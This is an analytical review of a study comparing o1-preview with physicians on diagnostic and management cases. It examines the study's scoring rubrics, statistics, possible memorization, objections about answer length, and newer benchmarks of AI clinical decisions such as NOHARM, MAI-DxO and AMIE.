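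Next steps make up a small part of the total score, so a participant could choose tests badly and still do well. As described in the preprint, each case is worth 23 points: 15 for three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, 2 for the final diagnosis, and 6 for three next steps. But the published percentages fit a total of 19 points much better. For example, 18.5 out of 19 is 97% and 14 out of 19 is 74%, and the other medians and quartiles also fall on whole or half points. A total of 19 would leave only 2 points for all the next steps, or about a tenth of the score instead of a quarter. The rubric as Goh and colleagues describe it can be read that way.

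| Group | Median (%) | Middle half (%) | o1-preview's lead (points) | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 97 | 95–100 | | | |
| GPT-4 alone | 92 | 82–97 | 4.4 | −19.0 to 27.7 | 0.7 |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76 | 66–87 | 18.6 | −2.0 to 39.3 | 0.076 |
| Physicians with conventional resources | 74 | 63–84 | 20.2 | −0.4 to 40.9 | 0.055 |

None of the three leads is statistically significant. The 20-point lead fell short mainly because o1-preview answered each case only once. Physicians vary a great deal on these cases, so in the mixed-effects model, six answers are not quite enough to rule out that a participant 20 points above their average is just an unusually strong member of a varied group.

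In the original trial, GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the same physicians, a significant lead (95% confidence interval 2 to 30, P = 0.03). Goh and colleagues had run GPT-4 three times on each case. GPT-4's lead is smaller than o1-preview's, but the statistical evidence for it is stronger, more because of the number of runs than because of any difference between the models.

o1-preview probably did better than the physicians, but the margin is very uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues write that it "performed comparably" to all three groups. That is reasonable for the comparison with GPT-4, where the estimated difference is small, but it's a poor description of a 20-point lead over physicians. The P value of 0.055 means that a gap at least this large would occur about 5.5% of the time if there were no real difference.

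The upper ends of the intervals are also impossible. If physicians average around 74%, a lead of 40.9 points would put o1-preview at about 115%. This can happen because the statistical model does not cap scores at 100%. The limited room for improvement also makes these cases nearly useless for comparing the two language models, because GPT-4's median of 92% leaves at most eight points for any successor to gain.

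Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman scored o1-preview's answers. Rodman had been one of the original trial's three graders, so the grading of these cases was closer to the trial's than the grading of the management cases was. The two graders' kappa was 0.42, which Brodeur and colleagues call moderate. It was calculated from only six answers, nearly all of them close to full marks, so the imbalance that affected the test plans probably lowered this figure too.

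### Whether o1-preview had seen the answers

The NEJM cases are published with their solutions, so o1-preview could have learned them in training. Brodeur and colleagues therefore compared its diagnoses on cases from before and after its October 2023 training cutoff. Its list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.59).

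This is mildly reassuring, but the check is not very sensitive. The percentages imply about 109 earlier cases and only 34 later ones, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 points in favor of the later cases to 23 points in favor of the earlier ones. Memorization could have raised the earlier scores substantially without this check detecting it. The two sets of cases may also have differed in difficulty, which could hide an effect of memorization or create the appearance of one.

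The check for memorization covered diagnosis but not the choice of tests. Memorization could help with both, since the decisive test and the disease both appear in a published case. The researchers could split the 136 scores for test choice at the same date, but with so many top scores, the comparison would probably be even less informative than the one for diagnosis.

o1-preview's plan for the Crohn's case is slight evidence against word-for-word recall. The case was published in 2022, well before the training cutoff, and its text identifies CT enterography as the first diagnostic test. A model reproducing that text would have included the test, but o1-preview suggested MR enterography and dozens of other tests instead. The model could still have recalled the diagnosis without the details.

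Memorization is less of a concern with the unpublished landmark cases. o1-preview scored 97% on them, so its diagnostic ability is hard to attribute mainly to memorized solutions. The cases have not stayed entirely private, though. Participants in the diagnosis trial worked through them with ChatGPT in late 2023, and the trial's supplement, published in October 2024, contains one vignette with its questions and rubric. Both exposures came after o1-preview's pretraining cutoff, so they matter mostly for tests of later models.

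## Objections to the 89 to 34 comparison and the replies, 2026

The most detailed public criticism of the management result is an eLetter, a short comment that *Science* publishes online alongside an article. Allen Lim, who writes on Substack as allenlimd, released the text in May 2026. Lim objects mainly that the scoring rewards answers that list everything and that physicians from an earlier study make a poor comparison group. Lim also credits the paper with real progress and writes that the objections "do not invalidate" it.

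Brodeur and colleagues don't appear to have answered the letter publicly, so most of the replies below come from the published data.

### Listing and length

According to allenlimd, the rubrics only add points, so a physician's focused answer, "even when the reasoning behind it is sharper", can't cover as many items as a model that lists everything.

Brodeur and colleagues raised a similar concern in the December 2024 preprint, where they named the model's verbosity as a possible cause of its high scores. The June 2025 revision and the published article list other limitations instead. The article doesn't give the length of o1-preview's management answers, so readers can't check whether the concern was justified.

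One reply is that many questions cap the credit available. This reply is strong for the atrial fibrillation case, where a physician who has named three of the five minor factors gains nothing by naming the other two. It is much weaker for the weight-loss question, where full marks require 19 items. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* acknowledges that accuracy is inherently hard to separate from thoroughness.

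Length and listing are slightly different problems, though, and the atrial fibrillation rubric shows why. Taken literally, it would give all 23 points to this:

> Enoxaparin 40 mg daily, TSH, echo, electrolytes. Yes; patient preference, CHA2DS2-VASc, HAS-BLED, episode duration, number of episodes. Apixaban. Yes; Zio patch; cost, monitoring period; anticoagulation plan, rate control, rhythm control.

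Enoxaparin at that dose is the preventive blood thinner, TSH is the thyroid test and HAS-BLED is a bleeding risk score. The list has about 240 characters, less than half the length of the physician's answer that scored 35%. The table compares it with the answers in the trial's supplement, using approximate lengths.

| Answer to the atrial fibrillation case | Characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bare list above | 240 | 100%, if graders take the rubric literally |
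| Low-scoring physician | 550 | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 2,300 | about 65%, by the reconstruction above |
| High-scoring physician | 2,900 | 91% |

An answer earns points for naming the right items, whether or not it argues for them. Padding earns nothing, and a short answer can get a high score, so the objection about length is fairly weak. The objection about listing is a good one, because the bare list contains no reasoning, although its writer would need to know quite a lot about atrial fibrillation.

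### How much text would explain the gap

In the trial, scores rose by about 0.3 points for every additional 100 characters. If that rate applied to o1-preview, its 41-point lead over GPT-4 would require

$$\frac{41}{0.3} \times 100 \approx 13{,}700$$

extra characters per case, or about 2,300 words. The 48.4-point lead over physicians with conventional resources would require about 16,100. According to the supplement to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, the confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the figure for the GPT-4 comparison could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 20,000 characters.

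That would be a very long answer. If GPT-4 typically wrote about 2,300 characters, as in the supplement, o1-preview would have had to write about 16,000, or seven times as much. This is not completely impossible, since the Crohn's test plan in the Brodeur and colleagues preprint answers a single question in roughly 2,200 characters, even after one of the physicians shortened what the table's caption calls "verbose rationales". Eight answers of that length would exceed 16,000 characters. But it would be odd to write as much about which heart monitor to choose as about the whole investigation of an undiagnosed illness.

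The calculation is a useful check on padding, but there are reasons to think the rate for o1-preview could be higher or lower than 0.3.

- The researchers estimated the rate from physicians typing for an hour. Answers with 13,700 extra characters are probably far outside the range of their data.
- The benefit of length has to run out eventually. Starting from GPT-4's average of 43.7%, a constant rate would take the score past 100% after about 18,800 extra characters. Caps make the benefit run out sooner.
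- Physicians who know more about a case may also write more about it, so some of the 0.3 points probably reflect knowledge instead of length.
- Some text earns points much faster than average. The two physicians in the supplement differ by about 2,350 characters and 57 percentage points, a rate of 2.4 points per 100 characters. At that rate, 41 points would take only 1,700 extra characters.

The first physician's answer was better as well as longer, so 2.4 isn't the effect of length alone. But it shows that a model writing dense, relevant lists could gain 41 points with far fewer than 13,700 extra characters. The arithmetic makes it very unlikely that o1-preview won through wordiness, but it doesn't show how much o1-preview gained by covering more of the list.

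If o1-preview wrote 5,000 more characters than GPT-4 on each case, which is only a guess, the extra length would account for 15 of the 41 points at the average rate, and the other 26 would need another explanation.

The better reply is GPT-4's median score of 42%. GPT-4 answered the same prompt as o1-preview, with no word limit and no deductions for wrong answers, so it should have scored much higher if a language model could do well just by listing things. In the atrial fibrillation case, it wrote about four-fifths as much as the high-scoring physician and scored about 26 points lower.

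Although GPT-4 was free to write at length, its sample answer is fairly compact, and o1-preview may have covered far more ground. The comparison with GPT-4 shows that o1-preview was better at producing what the panels wanted, but it can't show whether that came from better judgment about the patient or from a greater tendency to mention everything relevant.

Other medical tests of language models suggest that the effect of length varies a lot. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, answer length explained about 56% of the variation in total scores. Google's Gemini wrote about twice as much as Claude and GPT-4o and scored higher, but its lead disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length.

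Longer answers do not always get higher ratings. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, a test about hip replacement, they generally did, but GPT-4 matched GPT-4o on accuracy with about 20% fewer words. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a study about recovery from spinal surgery, longer answers got slightly lower ratings for completeness and quality, and length was unrelated to accuracy.

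In these tests, experts rated the quality of whole answers, whereas the Grey Matters graders counted points, so the test results can't be used to correct o1-preview's score for length. They do show that length can create an apparent lead in one test and make no difference in another, so its effect is worth measuring each time.

Publishing the lengths of the 15 answers would be a first step in testing whether length affected the scores. Adjusting for length statistically might not work well, because if nearly all of o1-preview's answers were longer than nearly all of the physicians', there would be few answers of similar length to compare. A more informative test would limit the answers by asking both physicians and a model for their three most important next steps, in order, and having graders mark only those. OpenAI has retired o1-preview, so that test would now require a newer model, but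 graders could still re-mark the saved answers using only the first few items under each question.

### Tests in which a longer list doesn't help

allenlimd sees a pattern across the paper's experiments. The model's advantage is said to be small or absent where the score measures focused judgment, and largest on the Grey Matters cases, where the score rewards listing most. As examples of focused judgment, the letter gives the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, the landmark cases and the estimates of probability.

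These examples don't fit well with the idea that o1-preview's advantage came mainly from listing more. The measure of dangerous diagnoses is the proportion of them that appear in the answer, so a longer list should raise it, but the model did not do significantly better than physicians. On the landmark cases it had an estimated 20-point lead, which missed significance largely because the researchers ran the model only once.

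The probability estimates are the strongest counterexample, because each answer is a single number, not a list. allenlimd correctly notes that everyone overestimated the chance of rare conditions, but the practitioners usually overestimated it by much more than o1-preview did. In the preprint's table, which covers four conditions, o1-preview's average error was smaller than the practitioners' on 11 of the 12 estimates. The exception was the chance of a urinary infection after a positive test.

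Two of the diagnosis experiments also limited how much a long list could help. On the NEJM case conferences, allenlimd points out that o1-preview's accuracy in a set of 101 cases was 66.3% when only its first diagnosis counted and 81.2% when any of its first ten did, so the longer list added about 15 points. But Brodeur and colleagues compared the model with physicians on both measures, and it did better on each. In the emergency room experiment, they capped everyone's list at five diagnoses, and o1 still did better than both attending physicians at triage.

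These results make it hard to believe that the o1 models look good only because they write long lists, but the results all concern diagnosis or probability. None of the paper's experiments compares the model with physicians on management while limiting how many suggestions each can make, so it remains unclear how much of the 48-point gap comes from the model's longer lists.

### Physicians from an earlier study

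Five of the six experiments used historical controls. allenlimd warns that such comparisons can confound the model's effect with differences between periods, changes in how strictly graders mark, and how the original volunteers were selected.

The summary that precedes the eLetter describes the physicians as "scored on different cases", which is wrong for the Grey Matters comparison. The eLetter itself does not contain this mistake. The physicians, GPT-4 and o1-preview all answered the same five cases, and graders used the same rubrics throughout. Using the same cases matters because the physicians' scores varied greatly from case to case, so a model tested on five different cases could have gained or lost many points by luck.

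The passage of time is probably a minor issue. The physicians answered the cases within about six months of the end of o1-preview's pretraining data, so they and the model had access to medical knowledge of about the same age. If recommended practice has changed since, knowing about the change earns no credit under a fixed rubric.

The way physicians work has also changed. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* cites a 2025 Elsevier study in which 20% of clinicians were already asking a language model for second opinions. The 34% median describes physicians who weren't allowed to do that. They were a sensible comparison group for a trial of GPT-4, but they are becoming less typical of practice. Comparing physicians with and without a current model would now be more useful.

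The grading is a more serious concern, because the physicians' answers and o1-preview's never went through the same blind grading. Evelyn Bin Ling and Priyank Jain graded o1-preview's answers, and Peter Brodeur, one of the paper's two lead authors, settled their disagreements. Like the trial's graders, all three co-wrote the study they graded for.

Generous marking could plausibly explain several of the 48 points, but not most of them. The physicians' working conditions also gave the model an advantage of unknown size. The objection is a good reason to distrust the exact size of the gap, but only a weak reason to doubt that o1-preview scored higher.

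allenlimd prefers the emergency room experiment, in which physicians and the model read the same records and graders marked them blind. The letter describes its lesson as an "information gradient", with the model's advantage greatest when little is known about the patient and fading as information accumulates. The published percentages give o1 these leads:

| Stage | Lead over physician 1 (points) | Lead over physician 2 (points) | Average lead (points) |
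|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 11.8 | 17.1 | 14.5 |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 10.6 | 19.8 | 15.2 |
| Admission | 2.7 | 11.9 | 7.3 |

o1's lead shrinks by admission, but not steadily. On average it was slightly larger at the second stage than at triage, so Brodeur and colleagues' claim that the gap was widest at triage holds for the first physician but not the second. With 76 patients, differences of a few points between stages could easily be due to chance.

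The eLetter also wrongly describes these figures as how often o1 listed the correct diagnosis first. The score counts an exact or very close diagnosis anywhere among the five.

The emergency room and management experiments measured different abilities on different scales, so the gap of roughly 15 points in the first does not show that the 48-point gap in the second is inflated. Each emergency room patient had a final diagnosis that an answer either included or missed, while a management plan could include any share of an expert panel's list. The smaller gap is better evidence because of how the researchers collected the data, but it concerns diagnosis rather than management.

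Scarce information can't easily explain the model's advantage on the management cases either. The Grey Matters vignettes give a physician most of what they need in a few clear paragraphs. If the model's advantage faded whenever information was plentiful, the gap on these cases should have been small.

### Harmful advice

The rubrics include no penalty for dangerous advice, and Brodeur and colleagues report no harm ratings for o1-preview's management answers. The earlier trial included such ratings for physicians, so the method already existed. An o1-preview answer could have scored 89% while containing a suggestion that would badly hurt the patient, and the published score would not show it.

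A partial reply is that leaving something out can also cause harm. A surgical patient who never gets a preventive blood thinner may develop a clot, and a patient whose doctor never asks about their wishes may get a treatment they would have refused. Since o1-preview evidently left out much less than the physicians did, its plans may have been safer in that respect.

The trial gives little support for assuming that higher scores mean safer care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but had similar harm ratings. A higher score therefore can't replace a safety rating, though the trial doesn't show that scores and safety are unrelated, because one person made the harm ratings and the difference in scores was modest.

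Rating the 15 existing answers would be worthwhile and could reveal an obvious problem, but it could not establish that o1-preview is safe. Even if none of the 15 were harmful, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 20%. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb, which puts the upper end of a 95% confidence interval at about 3/*n* when none of *n* independent answers is harmful.

The trial rated individual responses within a case. Rating the model's answers the same way, with four responses per answer, would give 60 ratings. If none were harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be 5%, but this counts every question three times. Counting only the 20 distinct questions raises the limit to 15%. The trial's reviewer judged that 7.5% of responses from physicians with conventional resources could cause severe harm, so a test of safety would need many more cases.

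Several academics who commented for the Science Media Centre also raised safety. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, said that benchmark results can measure the quality of a system's reasoning but not its safety, and added that the paper is careful about this. Aldo Faisal, a professor of AI and neuroscience at Imperial College London, was more critical. Asked about made-up information and over-reliance, Faisal said that both risks are real and that "this paper doesn't address them". Faisal also considers an error more dangerous when the answer is fluent.

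That last concern applies especially to the management cases. A physician reading a long plan that is nearly all sensible has less reason to stop at the one item that isn't. A small example is the trial's GPT-4 answer, which included an invented kidney disease in the middle of reasonable advice about blood thinners.

### Written cases and general medicine

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text, and mainly internal and emergency medicine. They also write that clinicians had to select and tidy the information in many benchmark cases, so the results may overstate how well models would do with messier records.

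The emergency room experiment partly addressed the objection that the cases were tidier than real records, because it used text straight from patients' records. That is a good answer for diagnosis, but the study had no equivalent test for management, in which o1-preview would read a raw hospital record, with its repeated notes and irrelevant results, and decide what to do next. The 89% median comes entirely from five cases that experts had written up to highlight particular decisions.

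The text-only format leaves out more in some cases than in others. According to Harvard Magazine, the management tasks ranged from antibiotics to goals of care, including end-of-life conversations. A written answer can contain most of what matters in a decision about antibiotics. In an end-of-life case, it can earn credit for saying that the doctor should ask what the patient values, but it doesn't test the difficult part, which is having the conversation.

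Joseph Alderman, an anesthetist and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, told the Science Media Centre that the right treatment for one patient may be wrong for another, even when the medical facts are very similar. The Grey Matters cases test some of this, since their scoring includes points for patient preference. But they supply the relevant circumstances in writing, whereas a doctor usually has to find them out.

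Two of the experts also questioned how far the results apply to other patients. Faisal said that success on Boston vignettes reveals little about a 78-year-old with a head injury in a London emergency department. Xing noted that the emergency room study had no analysis of where or for whom the model fails, for example whether its errors were more common in elderly patients or people who don't speak English. The five management cases are too few for such an analysis, since each kind of patient might appear once or not at all.

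Yet Faisal also gave the study its warmest praise, calling it "exemplary" as an evaluation and citing its many physician baselines, blinded comparisons on real emergency cases and validated rubrics. This praise is reasonable for the paper as a whole, but only some of it applies to the management result. The physicians in that experiment were a historical control, the article describes no blinding of o1-preview's answers, and the rubrics had not been validated outside the trial. The scale for written reasoning in the NEJM Healer experiment is a better example of a validated rubric.

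Faisal objected that o1 is a closed commercial system that outsiders can't fully audit. Faisal has a stake in this criticism, as the leader of a project to build an open alternative, Nightingale AI. The objection is still fair, because researchers can't inspect o1-preview's training data to see whether it included the podcast episodes behind the cases.

Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science at the University of Edinburgh, considered the study important and thought the models were beginning to look like useful tools for second opinions. But Harrison said the study alone doesn't change clinical practice, and wanted trials to check whether the tools reduce harm and avoid unnecessary tests. Harrison declared being an editor at *NEJM AI*, as are the paper's senior authors.

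*Science* published a commentary on the paper, *AI can reason like a physician—what comes next?*, by Hopkins and Cornelisse. Its text is more cautious than its title. The eLetter by allenlimd quotes its line that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor". Hopkins and Cornelisse add that matching physicians on authentic clinical tasks is fundamentally harder. The management experiment is closer to an examination, with written questions, a marking scheme and a time limit for the physicians.

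### What the researchers say the result means

In interviews, the researchers have claimed less than the headlines did. Arjun Manrai, a senior author of the paper, told Harvard Magazine that the findings do not mean that "AI replaces doctors", despite what some companies might say. But Manrai thinks they show a profound change in technology that will reshape medicine, and wants clinical trials to begin now. Manrai also said that a text-only test leaves out tasks such as listening to patients and looking at X-rays and heart tracings, and warned that models make mistakes and can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to tell people what they want to hear.

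Peter Brodeur told the magazine that management is probably more complex than diagnosis because it depends on context and subjective factors as well as the objective features of a case. For that reason, he said, it "probably doesn't come as a surprise" that a reasoning model does much better on management than both humans and GPT-4.

The extra reasoning could plausibly explain o1-preview's lead over GPT-4. A model that works through the patient's circumstances before answering should list more considerations, which earn about half the points in the atrial fibrillation case. But the experiment can't confirm this, because o1-preview and GPT-4 are different models and the extra reasoning is only one of several possible causes. A better test would run one model on the same cases with different amounts of reasoning and see whether more reasoning raised its score.

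Brodeur's explanation works less well for o1-preview's lead over humans. Physicians also reason about context, with far more experience of real patients, and they scored higher on the patient-specific questions than on the general ones. Brodeur and colleagues could help test the explanation by publishing o1-preview's scores for each type of question. A lead concentrated on patient-specific questions would favor Brodeur's explanation, while one concentrated on questions with long lists would favor allenlimd's.

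Adam Rodman, another senior author, describes the study mainly as a result about diagnosis. Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, quotes him calling it "a validation of the diagnostic performance" of these models. He mainly argues that this performance isn't just a product of tests such as vignettes, because it holds up with real clinical data. The emergency room experiment supports this argument, which responds directly to one of the most common criticisms of medical benchmarks. The management result has no such support, and Rodman doesn't claim that it does.

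Rodman also told Narang that models are good at working with information a physician has already gathered, but not at gathering it by examining patients, searching the record and calling other people. The Grey Matters cases contain this kind of prepared information. On that view, the 89% measures how well o1-preview plans after someone else has done much of the work by gathering the information.

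Rodman told Harvard Magazine that a model could run in the background over patients' records and look for diagnostic errors or missed opportunities, or give a second opinion when a doctor asks. Rodman was worried about "AI doctor companies" that want to remove doctors or reduce their supervision, and said the results don't support this. In both roles a physician still makes the decision, so a long list with a few unnecessary suggestions would be less dangerous than if the model ordered the tests itself, though the physician would still need time to sort through it.

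In DHI's *AI vs. physicians* (2026), Brodeur said, "In no way are we advocating that AI is ready to replace physicians". Brodeur regards the results as evidence that prospective studies are feasible, and wants researchers to test whether physicians make better decisions with the models than with conventional resources. The 2023–24 trial tested this with GPT-4, but the *Science* paper doesn't show whether o1-preview improves physicians' decisions, because no physician used the model on the management cases.

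Brodeur also told DHI that current benchmarks are saturated, with many models scoring so close to 100% that further improvement no longer shows. Faisal said much the same. The Grey Matters cases are approaching saturation too, since o1-preview's median leaves only 11 points to gain. A newer model could reach 100% on them, but that would be little evidence that its advice was better or safer. More demanding tests therefore need to measure something other than how much of an expert panel's list an answer covers.

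## Other tests of AI management decisions, 2025 to 2026

Several newer tests measure things the Grey Matters scores leave out, such as the harm a plan could do and what its tests would cost. None of them uses the five Grey Matters cases, so their scores can't be compared directly with o1-preview's 89%. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies comparing physicians with AI. It includes Grey Matters results for only two models, GPT-4 and o1-preview.

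### Counting harmful advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that scores each recommendation by the harm that could come from following it or leaving it out. They have since added newer models and a randomized study of physicians. The paper's authors include Priyank Jain, who graded o1-preview's management answers, and senior authors Ethan Goh and Adam Rodman, so NOHARM is not a fully independent check on the *Science* result, although its cases and scoring are new.

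The 100 cases come from real electronic consultations at Stanford in 2023 and 2024, in which a primary care doctor sent a specialist a question about a patient and the specialist replied after reading the patient's record. Physicians picked candidates from 4,356 such exchanges, and specialists approved ten in each of ten fields. The researchers changed details such as exact ages and lab values so that nobody could identify the patients. In 61% of cases, the specialists adjusted the recommendations slightly or added missing facts, so the cases are a little tidier than the originals.

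In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction after an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and other drugs to dampen the reaction. Wu and colleagues give GPT-5.5's answer as an example of a stronger response and Gemini's as a weaker one. Under the Grey Matters rules, a suggestion like Gemini's would simply earn no points.

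To build the rubrics, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions on every case, then merged duplicates, which left 4,249 possible actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should recommend the action, 3 or less means a doctor should not, and anything between is uncertain. The further a rating is from the middle, the worse the harm from getting it wrong. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

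The main score combines two measures. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that an answer includes, and precision is the share of the answer's listed actions that are appropriate. Actions count for more when more harm is at stake, with weights of 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. The F1 score is high only if both measures are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

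Suppose a case has three appropriate actions, weighted 24, 8 and 1, and two inappropriate ones, weighted 24 and 8. The table compares a short answer with one that lists everything. The last column shows their scores under a rubric that gives one point for each appropriate action and deducts none.

| Answer to the invented case | Precision | Recall | F1 | One point per good item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
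| Only the two most important actions | 100% | 97% | 98% | 67% |
| All five actions | 51% | 100% | 67% | 100% |

The two scoring systems rank the answers in opposite orders, so NOHARM addresses much of the objection to listing, at least for models that pad their plans with bad ideas. A model that adds harmless but unnecessary tests would be penalized less, because uncertain actions carry only a third of the usual weight. The raters also ignored financial costs.

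The models still have one possible advantage. Language models proposed the options, so the rubric may give no credit for an unusual but sensible idea that only a physician would think of.

### How often the models could cause severe harm

Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had an error with the potential for severe harm. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary doctor who does nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Compared with doing nothing, the worst model had about a third fewer cases with the potential for severe harm, and the best had about 92% fewer.

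Four clinical tools that search medical articles or guidelines before answering had the lowest error rates. General-purpose models did worse as a group, even when the researchers compared the clinical tools with the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. This supports the argument that a plan can be dangerous because of what it leaves out, and that thoroughness makes an answer somewhat safer. But o1-preview's management answers have no harm ratings, so this finding doesn't show that they were safe.

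The harm rates also don't measure injuries to patients. A plan with a severe omission is dangerous mainly if a doctor treats it as complete, and many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. A language model graded the answers and often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. The grading model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.80 compared with 0.78, so its strictness affects how to interpret the rates more than how accurate they are.

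Wu and colleagues also checked whether long answers had an unfair advantage. They reduced a model's recall when its answer was longer than the longest expert reference, and the ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation above 0.99 between the two rankings (1 means an identical order). This is evidence that length doesn't decide which model ranks highest. But the check compared models only with each other, so it can't show how much length contributes to a gap between models and physicians.

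The researchers also made ten versions of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice, such as an unrelated item in the medical history. Every model did worse on these versions. The Grey Matters experiment could not have detected this weakness, because all three o1-preview runs used the same text.

### Physicians with GPT-5.4

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues gave NOHARM cases to 101 attending physicians in internal, family and emergency medicine and general practice. Half worked at academic medical centers and most of the rest worked in community hospitals or private practice, so they resemble ordinary American doctors somewhat more than the volunteers in the 2023–24 trial did.

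Each physician answered six cases: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked, including other AI tools. Because every physician worked under all three conditions, the comparison is less sensitive to differences in skill between physicians. They also received nearly the same instructions as the models, including a request to be complete, whereas physicians in the 2023–24 trial had to guess how much to write.

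Physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, but the improvement was modest. Even assisted physicians scored below the leading models working alone, so explicitly asking physicians for a complete plan did not remove the models' lead.

Part of the reason is that many physicians made little use of GPT-5.4. Only 72 of the 101 sent it any messages, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 per case. Physicians also left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all of its suggestions to what they had already written, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4's advice in those chats scored on its own.

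This helps answer whether assisted physicians were deferring to the model, which the 2023–24 trial left open. On these cases, they more often made the opposite mistake and ignored good advice. The physicians also had good ideas missing from GPT-5.4's answers, since combining the two beat the model alone. Accepting every suggestion worked on average for this model and these cases, but it would be a bad rule for the melanoma patient if the suggestion came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

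The researchers also had a second model, instead of a physician, review the plans. This could improve a plan, but only if the final reviewer was a strong model. Review by another company's model worked better than having a model review its own work, evidently because different companies' models make somewhat different mistakes.

### A price on every test

In the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft researchers Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 NEJM case conferences into sequences of decisions. A physician or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask for everything else. Each diagnostic test adds to the bill, whereas o1-preview could list 30 tests at no cost when it chose tests for the NEJM cases.

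At each turn, the participant can ask about the patient's history and examination, order specific tests, or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case and reveals only what the participant asked for. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. The researchers had first tried replying "not available", but participants could tell from this that they were on the wrong track. Physicians checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

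Each visit costs $300, and test prices come mostly from a 2023 price list of a large US health system. Cost is only a rough measure of the burden on a patient, since a cheap procedure can be more painful than an expensive scan. But counting it does penalize a long list of tests when a short one would lead to the same diagnosis.

Microsoft built MAI-DxO for this test. The system has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth vetoes expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks that the orders are valid. The table gives the preprint's results.

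| Participant | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO set for highest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Without MAI-DxO, o3's costs were about 2.6 times the physicians'. With it, o3 was right about as often for $5,453 less per case, so most of the extra testing had added almost nothing to its accuracy. This supports the complaint that models order too many tests when nobody counts the cost. It also suggests that over-ordering is fairly easy to correct, because the underlying model was the same.

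The physicians' 20% figure was less convincing. They had a median of 12 years' experience, but Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) pointed out in *AI vs doctors* that the study had restricted the physicians' access to textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues. They also thought 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions.

*Science* published the peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026, and it partly answers the first criticism. According to Park's 2026 report for the Korean news site inews24, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, compared with 22% for physicians without references and 36% for physicians with textbooks and internet search. References narrowed the gap from 61 points to 47. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, which fits the comparison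 with physicians who had references. The higher figure of 3.7 times comes from the comparison with physicians who had none.

A fair test would still let generalists call a specialist. Park cites TechCrunch, a technology site, as saying that specialists or teams handle cases this difficult in practice. On data from US emergency admissions, which are probably closer to a generalist's usual work, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians did much better than on the rare cases, and the gap shrank to 33 points.

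MAI-DxO's results concern one part of management, deciding what to find out next. The participants never had to treat anyone. Success depended only on the diagnosis, although the graders accepted a slightly incomplete one if it would leave the treatment largely unchanged.

### Follow-up visits with simulated patients

In June 2026, *Nature* published *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers that is mainly about treatment. It tested AMIE, a research system that talks to patients by text. One part of AMIE holds the conversation, and another uses clinical guidelines to write the management plan. Google Research's 2026 page for the article lists Adam Rodman as an author, so this study too is linked to the *Science* paper.

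The 2025 preprint *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios from five specialties. Actors played the patients, as in a medical school practical exam. Each scenario lasted several visits, and the plan had to change if the patient's condition changed between visits or a treatment didn't work. Specialists and the actors rated the consultations without knowing which came from AMIE.

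This test includes the conversation with the patient, which the written Grey Matters cases can't assess. A physician or system that forgot to ask about an allergy would have to plan care without knowing about it.

Overall, AMIE managed patients as well as the physicians did. According to Nature Asia's (2026) summary of the article, AMIE was also more precise about treatments and tests and followed clinical guidelines more closely. In the clearest published comparison, which covers the first visit, AMIE's plans were appropriate overall in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for the physicians' plans, according to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*.

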